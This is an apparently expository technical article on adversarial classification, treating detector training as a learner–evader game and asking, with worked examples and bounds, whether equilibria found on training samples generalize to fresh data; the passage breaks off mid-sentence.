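# Whether learner–adversary equilibria computed on training samples generalize to the data distribution

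## The game on the training sample and the game on fresh data

Adversarial classification is the study of classifiers whose inputs come partly from an opponent who wants them to fail. Spam filtering is the standard example; others are malware detection, network intrusion detection and credit card fraud detection. In each case, one party trains a classifier on past examples to tell harmful items from harmless ones, and the opponent then reworks the harmful items until they pass. Spam senders, for instance, design message templates to score low with popular filters, as Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer noted in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012). Most machine learning assumes that the data a classifier is used on come from the same distribution as its training data, an assumption that fails when an opponent reacts to the classifier.

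Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, trace the game-theoretic treatment of this contest to a 2004 paper by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues. Much of the later work used simple linear models and examples from spam. Interest grew sharply after researchers found, around 2013, that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel it. The usual defence is to play the game during training, when the learner simulates an evader and looks for a classifier that holds up against it.

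The simulation, however, uses only the training data, and the real evader comes later with inputs from outside the sample. Training therefore solves the game on the sample, while the detector's owner cares about the same game on fresh data. A solution to the first game may not be close to a solution to the second.

### Players, losses and risks

The learner picks a classifier $h$, a rule that gives every input $x$ a label; for a detector, the labels are "harmful" and "benign". The evader submits an altered version of an input in its place. The possible alterations are limited because malware must still run and a spam message must still make its offer. The perturbation set $U(x)$ contains all the versions of $x$ that the evader may submit, normally including $x$ itself. Research on images mostly uses the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount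 $\varepsilon$, but the definitions below work for any non-empty set.

Let $y$ be the correct label of $x$. The robust loss of $h$ on the example $(x,y)$ is its worst loss over $U(x)$: 1 if at least one permitted alteration gets a wrong label, 0 if none does. For a training sample $S$ of $m$ examples, drawn independently from a data distribution $D$, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, define two averages of this loss:

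$$\hat R(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \sup_{z\in U(x_i)}\mathbf 1[h(z)\neq y_i],\qquad R(h)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf 1[h(z)\neq y]\Big].$$

Here $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, and the supremum represents the evader's choice. $\hat R$ is the empirical robust risk, and $R$ is the population robust risk, the expected robust loss on a fresh example. The difference $R(h)-\hat R(h)$ is the robust generalization gap. Since the learner can compute $\hat R$, at least in principle, a common method is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses a classifier with the lowest empirical robust risk from some class $H$. But the learner's goal, as Montasser and colleagues point out, is a low $R$, which the learner cannot compute because $D$ is unknown.

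Each risk corresponds to a zero-sum game, in which the learner's loss is the evader's gain. The payoff is the average loss on the $m$ training examples in the sample game and the expected loss on a fresh example in the population game. Treating the games as zero-sum assumes the worst case. A spammer's profit is not exactly the filter's loss, so Brückner and colleagues give the two players separate cost functions. In the sample game, as Gao and colleagues formulate it, the evader's strategy is a list of $m$ altered training points, whereas in the population game it is a function that assigns an alteration to every possible input.

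### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The concept suits games in which both players move at once, and an equilibrium may require them to randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example on the real line. Half of the data sit at 0 and have the label −1; a quarter sit at −1 and a quarter at 1, all with the label +1. The evader may move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels everything above 1/2 as positive, and another labels everything below −1/2 as positive. Each errs on a quarter of the data without an evader and on all of the data with one. A learner who tosses a coin between them lowers the robust risk to 3/4, because the evader has to move a point at 0 either left or right and so fools only one of the two.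 If the evader always moved these points right, the learner could switch to the second classifier and reduce the risk to 1/2. The evader must therefore toss a coin as well, and then neither player can gain by changing strategy. Meunier and colleagues also prove that, with randomization on both sides and mild conditions on the loss, the game has an approximate Nash equilibrium for any tolerance, however small, in which the learner's robust risk exceeds the value of the game by no more than that tolerance.

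A Stackelberg equilibrium is the best commitment for a player who moves first, given that the other sees it and responds optimally. If the learner moves first in the sample game, its best commitment is the classifier that minimizes $\hat R$, so RERM computes the learner's Stackelberg strategy. Gao and colleagues prove that such equilibria exist for neural networks of a fixed size with bounded parameters, where a Nash equilibrium without randomization need not exist. They also find that, on a finite sample, the learner's loss is at least as high when it goes first as when both players move at once, and at least as high when both move at once as when the evader goes first, because going first reveals a player's choice to the opponent.

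A deployed detector has in effect moved first in its game with the evader. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, list three conditions for a learner to safely play a Nash strategy: the evader must be rational, the equilibrium must be unique, and the evader must have no information about the model. A spammer who can send test messages through the filter already violates the last condition. Uniqueness is a concern in games that are not zero-sum, where a learner who plays one equilibrium against an evader who plays another may do arbitrarily badly. In a zero-sum game, the learner's strategy in any Nash equilibrium also minimizes its worst-case loss, so it is also optimal when the learner moves first, as in a Stackelberg game. Whether the learner's strategy generalizes to fresh data is therefore the same question for Nash and Stackelberg equilibria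 in zero-sum games.

For a neural network nobody can solve the sample game exactly, and adversarial training approximates a solution. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each training step searches for a damaging perturbation of every example in a batch, against the current network, and then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss $L$ on the perturbed inputs. The search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

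$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{U(x)}\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big),$$

that is, take a step of size $\alpha$ in a direction that raises the loss, then return to the nearest point of $U(x)$. PGD finds a bad perturbation but not certainly the worst one, and *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) describes games in which the alternation of best attack and best classifier may never settle. A trained network is thus at most an approximate equilibrium strategy, even on its own training data.

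### One sample, many equilibria

Suppose a detector gives each file a suspicion score and flags the file if the score is at least $t$. The learner chooses only $t$. The evader can lower the score of each piece of malware by up to 1 and does not change benign files. The training sample contains two benign files, with scores 1 and 2, and two pieces of malware, with scores 6 and 9.

The detector passes both benign files only if $t$ exceeds 2. The evader can move the malware at 6 down to 5 and the malware at 9 down to 8, so the detector catches both only if $t$ is at most 5. Every threshold with $2 < t \le 5$ therefore has zero empirical robust risk. Each is an equilibrium because the learner cannot reduce its risk below zero and the evader cannot get any malware past the detector. No other threshold is an equilibrium, since the learner could move into this range and reach zero risk whatever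 the evader did.

Now suppose scores are spread uniformly between 0 and 3 for fresh benign files and between 4 and 10 for fresh malware.

| Threshold $t$ | Robust loss on the sample | Fresh benign files flagged | Fresh malware missed, no evasion | Fresh malware missed, with evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

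At $t=5$, the one sixth of malware that scores between 4 and 5 escapes even without evasion, and with evasion the one third that scores below 6 escapes. At $t=3$, the detector makes no errors at all. At $t=4$, it would make no errors on an ordinary test without an evader, but one sixth of fresh malware can evade it. Nothing in the sample favours 3 over the other thresholds. A learner who chooses the midpoint between 2 and 5 gets 3.5 and misses one twelfth of the malware under evasion.

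Neural networks have the same surplus of solutions, in many more dimensions. Gao and colleagues consider a payoff that counts errors and assume that the trained parameters are random values, so that exact ties between two labels do not occur. Then every network whose parameters are close enough to those of an equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the sample game. They tried to use this freedom to improve two small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. After adversarial training, they retrained each network on unaltered images while letting its parameters change by at most 3%. For the more accurate network, accuracy under attack barely changed (40.08% before, 40.06% after), while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 72.2% to 75.4%. This gain is in ordinary accuracy, not robust loss on fresh data, but it illustrates how much networks with similar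 robust loss can differ.

### Three meanings of "the equilibrium generalizes"

The claim that an equilibrium generalizes may be about value, meaning that the classifier $\hat h$ found on the sample has nearly the same robust loss on fresh data, so $R(\hat h)-\hat R(\hat h)$ is small. This difference is the robust generalization gap, which experimenters usually report with a test set in place of the population. For example, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) subtracts robust accuracy on test images from robust accuracy on training images, both under a ten-step PGD attack. The gap can be wide. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that, under attack, classified all of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 47% of the test images.

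The claim may instead be that $\hat h$ is near-optimal, meaning that $R(\hat h)-\min_{h\in H}R(h)$ is small and $\hat h$ does almost as well on fresh data as the best classifier the learner could have chosen with full knowledge of $D$. Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022), in *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?*, call this difference the primal gap. The most demanding claim is that the learner's and evader's strategies in the sample equilibrium are close to their strategies in an equilibrium of the population game.

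A strategy that is optimal on the sample can remain optimal on fresh data even if its value changes. Suppose instead that, in the threshold example, a tenth of fresh malware looks benign, with scores between 0 and 3, and half of all fresh files are malware. With probability 81%, a sample with two pieces of malware contains none of the disguised ones, and the sample game then has a value of zero. On fresh data, $t=3$ has a robust risk of 5%. No other threshold does better, so 3 is still optimal, even though the sample game's value understated the risk.

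In the other direction there is a useful implication. For any fixed classifier, the average of $\hat R$ over random samples equals $R$. Let $h^*$ be the best classifier for the population. The lowest empirical risk on a sample is at most $\hat R(h^*)$, and so on average it is at most $R(h^*)$. If $\hat h$ minimizes $\hat R$ exactly, it follows that

$$\mathbb E\big[R(\hat h)-R(h^*)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb E\big[R(\hat h)-\hat R(\hat h)\big].$$

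So a small gap in value guarantees near-optimality on average over samples. If training stops short of the minimum, the shortfall on the sample adds to the right-hand side. Ozdaglar and colleagues attribute the guarantee to the evader's freedom to pick a perturbation for each example separately. Maximizing the average loss is then the same as averaging the maximum losses, so the game reduces to ordinary minimization with the robust loss in place of the usual one.

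When the opponent has to choose a single move for the whole data set, the implication can fail, and Ozdaglar and colleagues construct a case. The learner picks a number $w$ between 0 and 1, the opponent picks one number $\theta$ from a range that widens with the sample size $n$, and the loss on a data point $z$ is

$$\tfrac12 w^2-\Big(\frac{\theta^2}{2n^2}-z\theta+1\Big)w,$$

where $z$ is noise with mean zero. In the population the noise cancels, the opponent's best move is $\theta=0$, and the learner should choose $w=1$. In a sample the average noise $\bar z$ is not quite zero. The opponent can exploit it with $\theta=n^2\bar z$, which adds $\tfrac12(n\bar z)^2w$ to the loss, and because the noise is of size $1/\sqrt n$, the quantity $n\bar z$ does not shrink as the sample grows. The learner retreats to a smaller $w$ for no good reason. The loss on the sample is never lower than the loss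 on the population, so the gap in value looks harmless, yet the expected distance from the optimum stays at 0.02 or more. A spammer who must settle on one template for an entire campaign is perhaps nearer to this case than to the evader of the threshold example.

Closeness of strategies requires more than either of the other claims. In the threshold example, the population game has a single equilibrium threshold, 3, while the sample game has an interval of them. The evader's equilibrium strategy is not unique in either game, because every move fails equally against $t=3$. *Dictionary-Transform Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) studies a different game, between a generator of artificial data and an opponent who tries to distinguish that data from real data. It shows that, for a sample of size $N$, the payoff at the sample equilibrium is within a constant times $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/N}$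 of the payoff at the population equilibrium with probability $1-\delta$. To show that the strategies also converge, the proof has to assume that the population equilibrium is isolated, with no other equilibria arbitrarily near it. For adversarial training itself, *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) proves that robust classifiers and optimal attacks computed on samples both converge to their population counterparts.

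### The evader moves again at test time

For a detector, near-optimality is the useful guarantee, because training produces a classifier and a list of perturbations to the training points, but only the classifier is deployed. In the threshold example with $t=5$, the simulated evader could do no better than move 6 to 5 and 9 to 8, and the detector caught both. A real evader with malware that scores 5.5 probes the detector and lowers the score to 4.5, below the threshold. Neither training perturbation applies to this file. Brückner and Scheffer warn against treating the transformed training sample as test data, because test data are generated only after both players have committed to their choices.

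The evader's half of the sample equilibrium therefore need not generalize, because the population robust risk $R$ already allows for a new, optimal response to the fixed detector on every input. If $R$ is low, the classifier is safe from most attacks by any evader who stays within the perturbation sets and starts from inputs that follow $D$, whatever the simulated evader did. This does not cover data that drift over time. The learner also doesn't have to rely on the value of the sample game, since a held-out test set gives a direct estimate of $R(\hat h)$, although the estimate is too low when the attack is weak. The learner does need theory to determine how much better some other classifier in $H$ would have done, because a test set does not show this.

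In Montasser and colleagues' definition of robust learning, a learning rule succeeds if, for every distribution $D$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ it outputs a classifier whose population robust risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $H$. The sample complexity is the smallest number of training examples that makes this possible. A proper learner must output a member of $H$, while an improper learner may output another classifier, such as a majority vote among several members.

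An earlier AI Alignment Forum post, *equilibria in adversarial supervised learning*, which sets out an idea of Jessica Taylor's, left a result of similar form as a theorem to prove. In its game, the adversary chooses among several distributions, and the learner gets a sample from each. The theorem would be that if $H$ has finite VC dimension, a minimax strategy for the game that treats the samples as the whole distributions is also approximately minimax for the real game. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, without an evader, a class is learnable exactly when this number is finite.

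Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold can flag the lower of two scores and pass the higher. In the example above, the sample game with thresholds quickly approaches the population game as the sample grows. With $m$ pieces of malware in the sample, the highest equilibrium threshold is the lowest malware score in the sample minus 1. On average, $1/(m+1)$ of fresh malware escapes this threshold under evasion, which is a third for two examples and one percent for 99.

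## When an equilibrium on the sample is close to one on the population

If two games have nearly the same payoffs for every pair of strategies, an equilibrium of one is an approximate equilibrium of the other. The proof takes only a few lines. Showing that the sample and population payoffs are close is harder, and for some games they are not close at any sample size.

### The transfer lemma

Two games are comparable only if the players have the same strategies in both. A list of $m$ altered training points has no payoff in the population game, because it leaves open what the evader does with a fresh input. So let the evader's strategy be a rule $a$ that assigns a permitted alteration $a(x,y)\in U(x)$ to every possible example, whether or not it is in the sample. The payoffs are then

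$$L_S(h,a)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf 1[h(a(x_i,y_i))\ne y_i],\qquad L_D(h,a)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbf 1[h(a(x,y))\ne y].$$

A player's regret at a pair $(h,a)$ is the most the player could gain by switching strategy while the opponent's strategy stays fixed. The pair is a $\gamma$-equilibrium if neither player's regret exceeds $\gamma$. A Nash equilibrium is a $\gamma$-equilibrium with $\gamma=0$.

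The lemma assumes that $|L_S(h,a)-L_D(h,a)|\le e$ for every detector $h$ and every rule $a$ that the players may use. Its conclusion is that every $\gamma$-equilibrium $(\hat h,\hat a)$ of the sample game is a $(\gamma+2e)$-equilibrium of the population game. To prove it for the learner, compare $\hat h$ with any other detector $h$:

$$L_D(\hat h,\hat a)\le L_S(\hat h,\hat a)+e\le L_S(h,\hat a)+\gamma+e\le L_D(h,\hat a)+\gamma+2e.$$

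The outer steps each add $e$ for moving between the sample and population games, and the middle step holds because $\hat h$ has regret at most $\gamma$ on the sample. The same argument with the inequalities reversed applies to the evader.

The lemma is a standard tool for studying simulation-based games, such as models of ad auctions or energy markets, where no formula gives the payoffs but a simulator returns noisy samples of them. Analysts average the samples into an "empirical game" and solve that. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) proves the lemma for any number of players, whether or not the game is zero-sum. The assumption is symmetric between the two games, so every exact equilibrium of the population game is also a $2e$-equilibrium of the sample game. A list of all the $2e$-equilibria of the sample game therefore includes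 every exact equilibrium of the population game, and everything on the list is at worst a $4e$-equilibrium of the population game. The exact equilibria of the two games may not match, because a small change in payoffs can create or destroy an exact equilibrium.

The payoff of a randomized pair of strategies also differs by at most $e$ between the games, because it is a weighted average of the payoffs of unrandomized pairs. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) extends the reasoning beyond equilibria. If a property of a game changes by at most $\lambda$ times the largest change in any payoff, then payoffs accurate to $\varepsilon/\lambda$ give the property to within $\varepsilon$. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) cites the lemma as a main reason for designing algorithms that approximate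 the whole game well.

In a zero-sum game the bound is a little tighter. The two regrets at $(\hat h,\hat a)$ add up to $\max_a L(\hat h,a)-\min_h L(h,\hat a)$. Moving from the sample to the population raises the first term by at most $e$ and lowers the second by at most $e$, so the sum of the regrets grows by at most $2e$.

### An evader who memorizes the sample

The lemma's assumption is demanding because it must hold for every rule the evader may use. If the evader may use any rule at all, it can apply the most damaging alteration to each of the $m$ training inputs and leave every other input unchanged. No attack does better on the sample, but this one does nothing on fresh data, since a fresh input almost never coincides with a training input if inputs vary continuously. In the threshold example with $t=5$, this rule gets about a third of the malware in a large sample past the detector,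 but only a sixth of fresh malware, all of which would escape without alteration. More data don't narrow the difference.

One remedy is to restrict the evader to simple rules. If the evader can change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst alteration for a linear classifier shifts every feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that hurts the classifier. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* points out that this shift depends on the label and the signs of the classifier's weights, but not on the input. With $d$ features and no zero weights, the evader therefore needs only $2^d$ rules, and a rule that works on the sample has some chance of working on other data.

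The other remedy is to drop the evader's half of the equilibrium, which a deployed detector does not use. Suppose only that $|\hat R(h)-R(h)|\le e$ for every detector $h$. If $\hat h$ comes within $\gamma$ of the lowest empirical robust risk, the same three steps give

$$R(\hat h)\le \hat R(\hat h)+e\le \hat R(h)+\gamma+e\le R(h)+\gamma+2e$$

for every $h$ in the class. The evader may now use any rule, because the robust loss already includes the best alteration of each example, fresh ones included. For the learner, then, an approximate solution of the sample game transfers even when the simulated attack is useless on new inputs.

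### A finite list of detectors

How large is $e$? Take a list of $N$ detectors, fixed before the learner sees the sample. For any one of them, the robust losses on the $m$ examples are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean $R(h)$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of such numbers strays from its mean, gives

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(h)-R(h)|>e\big)\le 2\exp(-2me^2).$$

The probability that at least one of $N$ detectors strays this far is at most $N$ times as large. This step is the union bound. Setting the total equal to $\delta$ and solving for $e$ yields

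$$e=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 1,000 detectors, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, $e=\sqrt{\ln(40{,}000)/20{,}000}\approx0.023$. The detector with the lowest empirical robust risk is then within 0.046 of the best on the list.

The figure is the same without an evader, because the robust loss is still a function of an example with values between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on how hard the evader had to search for the alteration. A larger perturbation set doesn't make the robust risk harder to estimate, though it may raise that risk for every detector on the list, so that even the best performs poorly.

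The number of detectors has little effect on $e$, because it enters through a logarithm. A single detector tested on 10,000 held-out examples has $e\approx0.014$, and a million detectors at the same sample size have $e\approx0.030$. The value 0.030 also applies to 1,000 detectors facing 1,000 fixed attack programs, because they form a million pairs. In that game the full lemma applies to both players, and their population regrets at an exact sample equilibrium add up to at most 0.059. Sample size has a larger effect, and halving $e$ takes four times as many examples.

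For rich classes, the calculation gives no useful bound. A neural network with 10 million parameters, stored as 32-bit numbers, is one of $2^{320{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks, and the list has to include every network that training might have produced. With 50,000 examples, the formula gives $e\approx47$, which is useless because the risk cannot exceed 1. Reaching $e=0.1$ would take about 11 billion examples. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues face the same problem in large games, where Hoeffding's inequality with a correction for many estimates eventually requires too many samples. They instead use Rademacher averages, which measure how closely the game's payoffs can match random signs on the actual sample. Strategies with nearly identical payoffs then add little to the error.

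The union bound counts such near-duplicates separately, so it fails even for thresholds, which are easy to learn although there are infinitely many of them. A threshold can split $m$ distinct scores in only $m+1$ ways, so a more careful argument counts these patterns instead of the thresholds. With an evader, the argument has to count patterns of robust losses. There can be far more of these than patterns of labels, and for some classes of finite VC dimension, no sample size makes the empirical and population robust risks uniformly close.

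### Measures for learners who face one opponent

The argument through robust risk relies on an evader who alters each example separately. When the opponent makes a single move $\theta$ against the whole data set, the choice of measure matters. Let $r(w,\theta)$ be the expected loss of a learner who plays $w$, let $r(w)=\max_\theta r(w,\theta)$, and let $r_S$ be the corresponding quantities on the sample. Ozdaglar and colleagues compare three measures:

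| Measure | Definition on the population | How researchers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Primal risk | $r(w)$ | Compare it with $r_S(w)$ to see whether the value generalizes |
| Primal gap | $r(w)-\min_{w'}r(w')$ | Check whether the learner's choice is near-optimal |
| Primal-dual risk | $\max_{\theta'}r(w,\theta')-\min_{w'}r(w',\theta)$ | Check whether the pair is near an equilibrium |

Their example of an opponent who exploits the average noise shows how the primal risk can mislead. The quantity $s=n\bar z$ behaves like a standard normal variable at every sample size. The worst-case loss is $r(w)=\tfrac12w^2-w$ on the population and $r_S(w)=\tfrac12w^2-(1-\tfrac12s^2)w$ on the sample. When $s=1$, the learner picks $w_S=\tfrac12$, where the loss is $-\tfrac18$ on the sample and $-\tfrac38$ on the population. Judged by the primal risk, the solution does better on fresh data than in training, by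 $\tfrac14$. But its population loss is still $\tfrac18$ above the optimum of $-\tfrac12$, which is reached at $w=1$. Averaged over $s$, this shortfall is about 0.135, compared with 0.5 for the worst possible choice of $w$.

For a learner who solves the sample game exactly, the measures are linked by

$$\underbrace{r(w_S)-\min_w r(w)}_{1/8}=\underbrace{r(w_S)-r_S(w_S)}_{-1/4}+\underbrace{\min_w r_S(w)-\min_w r(w)}_{3/8}.$$

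The primal risk omits the last difference. This difference is zero or negative on average when the evader treats examples separately, but a shared opponent can make it positive. The example does not contradict the transfer lemma, because the opponent's range widens as the sample grows, and at the opponent's best move the payoffs in the two games differ by $s^2w$, which does not shrink.

A similar effect can occur in the game between a generator of artificial data and a discriminator that tries to tell its output from real data. If the generator reproduces the real distribution perfectly, a discriminator with unlimited data can only guess. But in high dimensions, a finite set of real items and a finite set of generated ones almost surely lie apart, so a flexible enough discriminator separates them without error. The sample game therefore looks worse for this generator than the population game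 does, unless the sample is exponentially large in the dimension.

Ozdaglar and colleagues also show that this difference is at most $4LC/\sqrt n$ for losses that are concave in the opponent's move. Here $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with $\theta$ at the learner's best population strategy, and $C$ is the farthest from zero that the opponent may need to go to play a best response on a sample. If $L$ and $C$ are fixed, the difference vanishes as the sample grows. In the noise example, $C$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the bound correctly gives no useful guarantee.

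The dependence on $C$ suggests that a learner may generalize better against an opponent who does not fully exploit the sample. In the noise example, a learner who takes one gradient step from zero against an unoptimized opponent reaches the right answer, $w=1$, but one who takes that step against the opponent's best response reaches $w_S$. Ozdaglar and colleagues saw a related effect when training a generator of handwritten digits. With ten discriminator updates per generator update, the images were worse and the discriminator's weights were much larger than with one. These results are not a reason to weaken the attack in adversarial training, because the evader in that setting has a separate move for each example.

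For learners with many parameters, even the bounds that cover all strategies at once require large samples. *Generalization Bounds of Nonconvex-(Strongly)-Concave Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2022) compares the slopes of the worst-case loss on the sample and on the population, because no practical method is sure to find the minimum of a nonconvex loss. If the learner has $d$ parameters and the loss is concave in the opponent's move, a sample of order $d/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithmic factors, brings the slopes within $\varepsilon$ of each other everywhere. If the loss also curves downward in the opponent's move at a guaranteed rate, so that the opponent's best move is unique and stable, order $\kappa^2d/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, where $\kappa$ is large when that curvature is weak. A point where the worst-case loss is nearly flat on the sample is then nearly flat on the population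 too, though it may still be far from the best solution.

The primal-dual risk is the sum of the two regrets, so it directly measures what the transfer lemma is about, but it can reach zero only if an equilibrium exists. In the game on the real line from the first section, suppose the learner is limited to the two classifiers there and cannot randomize. Each classifier has a robust risk of 1, but against any evader strategy, at least one of them has a risk of at most 3/4. The primal-dual risk is therefore at least 1/4 for every pair of strategies, even with unlimited data, although the learner cannot do any better. The primal gap is zero in this case, and it is the better measure for a detector without randomization.

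### Randomized detectors

The theorem of Meunier and colleagues on approximate equilibria with randomization holds for any data distribution, including the one that puts weight $1/m$ on each training example, so the sample game and the population game both have such equilibria. The theorem does not relate the equilibria of one game to those of the other. In its formulation, the evader picks a distribution of altered examples that can be reached from the data by moving each point at most $\varepsilon$. A distribution reachable from the sample is generally not reachable from the population, so the evader has different strategies in the two games and the lemma cannot match them pair by pair.

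The finite-sample results in the same paper concern a different error, which is how far the learner is from solving the game on the training sample. They don't bound the difference between that game and the one on fresh data. To compute a good mixture of $L$ classifiers, Meunier and colleagues replace the worst alteration of each example with a smoothed maximum over $k$ random alterations. With losses between 0 and 1, the sampling error is of order $e^{1/\alpha}\sqrt{\ln L/k}$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means less smoothing. Less smoothing brings the problem closer to the original one but increases this bound, so at $\alpha=0.1$ the factor $e^{1/\alpha}$ is about 22,000. If the learner can instead find the worst alteration of each example exactly, a simpler method gets within $2\sqrt{L/T}$ of the optimum after $T$ steps, or 0.063 for ten classifiers and 10,000 steps.

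An extension of the earlier calculation closes this gap for a mixture of a few fixed detectors. The robust loss of a mixture on an example is the highest probability of error that the evader can cause. The coin toss on the real line showed that this is not the average of the detectors' own robust losses, so bounding each detector separately is not enough. But changing the mixing weights changes the robust loss by at most half the sum of the absolute changes, so we can apply the union bound to a fine grid of weights and add a small amount for rounding. For ten detectors, weights in steps of 0.001 give about $3\times10^{21}$ mixtures. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.052 for the grid, and rounding adds 0.005, so $e\approx0.057$. The learner's randomized strategy therefore transfers with an error of at most 0.114 against an evader who may use any rule,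 including a randomized one.

The experiments are consistent with this, though they don't test the bound. On artificial two-dimensional data, Meunier and colleagues drew 1,000 training points and mixed ten linear classifiers. The mixture had a lower robust risk than the best single classifier once the evader could move points by more than 2. On CIFAR-10, they trained mixtures of neural networks and gained more than one percentage point of robust accuracy over a single adversarially trained network. Adding networks also appeared to reduce overfitting, but training took so much computation that they ran each setup only twice and kept the better run.

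### When the evader is almost indifferent

So far, the evader's gain has equaled the learner's loss. If the two differ, the game is general-sum, and a learner who moves first has to predict which response the evader will prefer. A tiny error in the evader's estimated profits can change that prediction and, as a result, greatly change the learner's loss.

Suppose a spam filter's owner chooses between detectors A and B. Against A, the spammer can rewrite the text or put it in an image. These two options are almost equally profitable for the spammer, but A handles rewritten text well and images badly.

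| Detector | Spammer's response | True profit | Profit estimated on the sample | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rewrite the text | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.1 |
| A | Use an image | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.9 |
| B | Either | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.5 |

The spammer rewrites the text, so A is the better choice, with a loss of 0.1. On the sample, images look slightly more profitable, so the learner expects a loss of 0.9 from A, picks B and loses 0.5. That is 0.4 more than it would have lost with A, although no estimate is off by more than 0.002. If the true and estimated profits were swapped, the learner would pick A, expecting a loss of 0.1, and lose 0.9. If each message's profit were either 0 or 1, the learner would need about half a million observations of each response before the difference of 0.002 was twice its standard error.

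The transfer lemma still holds here. It guarantees that the predicted response is nearly optimal for the spammer, but not that the learner's loss is nearly the same under every nearly optimal response.

In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021) prove that no method avoids the problem. For every sample size $n$ and every learning algorithm, there is a game with two choices for each player in which the algorithm falls short of the optimum by at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/3. Their proof uses two games that differ only in which of two responses the follower prefers. The margin of preference is $1/\sqrt{13.5n}$, which for 10,000 observations is 0.0027, too small to detect reliably. No sample size is therefore enough for all games, although enough data will reveal the follower's preference in any one game where it is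 clear.

To measure the unavoidable loss, let $B_\varepsilon(h)$ be the set of responses to $h$ whose profit is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest, and let $\ell(h,b)$ be the learner's loss under response $b$. In terms of losses, the gap that Bai and colleagues define is

$$\mathrm{gap}_\varepsilon=\min_h\max_{b\in B_\varepsilon(h)}\ell(h,b)-\min_h\max_{b\in B_0(h)}\ell(h,b).$$

It is how much worse the learner does by preparing for every nearly optimal response instead of only the optimal ones. In the spam example, it is zero for $\varepsilon$ below 0.002 and jumps to 0.4 when $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.002.

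Their algorithm observes every pair of moves equally often. It treats as possible any follower response whose estimated profit is within $\tfrac34\varepsilon$ of the highest, then picks the leader's move with the best worst-case outcome over those responses. If the leader has $A$ moves and the follower has $B$, about $AB/\varepsilon^2$ observations, up to logarithmic factors, bring the leader within $\mathrm{gap}_\varepsilon+\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Bai and colleagues also show that with substantially fewer observations, no algorithm can guarantee a better result in every game. If the follower's best response to each move beats the next best by more than $\varepsilon$, the gap is zero and only the estimation error $\varepsilon$ remains.

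The gap is also zero in every zero-sum game, because responses that are almost equally good for the evader are almost equally bad for the learner. Real evasion may be close enough to zero-sum for the gap to be small. Suppose the evader's profit equals the learner's loss minus an attack cost of at most $\tau$. Against a given detector, let $P$ be the highest profit available. Every response then causes a loss of at most $P+\tau$, while the evader's best response causes a loss of at least $P$, so the gap is at most $\tau$. A learner who ignores the cost and plays the zero-sum game also gives up at most $\tau$. In the spam example, the learner's loss does not follow the spammer's profit in this way, and treating the game as zero-sum would lead to B.

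*Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (Balcan, Fragkia and Harris, 2026) avoids estimating profits by assuming that the leader already knows every follower type's payoffs and how each type breaks ties. The leader uses samples only to learn which type to expect in which context. The number of samples needed depends on the range of possible links between context and type, and also on the leader's payoffs, because confusing two types does no harm when one strategy works well against both. A detector's owner would have to know spammers' profits precisely to use this result, because an error of 0.002 in the assumed profits could still reverse the predicted response.

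## Generalization bounds for neural networks and for adversarial training

Two approaches bound generalization error without a union bound over every network that training might have produced. One measures how easily a class of classifiers can fit random noise, and its bound holds for every classifier in the class. The other measures how much the training procedure's output depends on any single training example.

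### Fitting random signs

Toss a coin for each of the $m$ training examples and give it the sign $\sigma_i=+1$ or $\sigma_i=-1$. Then look for the classifier whose losses agree best with the signs, with high losses where the sign is positive and low losses where it is negative. The Rademacher complexity of a class is the best agreement that any of its classifiers achieves, averaged over coin tosses and samples. If $f_h(x,y)$ is the robust loss of $h$ on $(x,y)$, the complexity is

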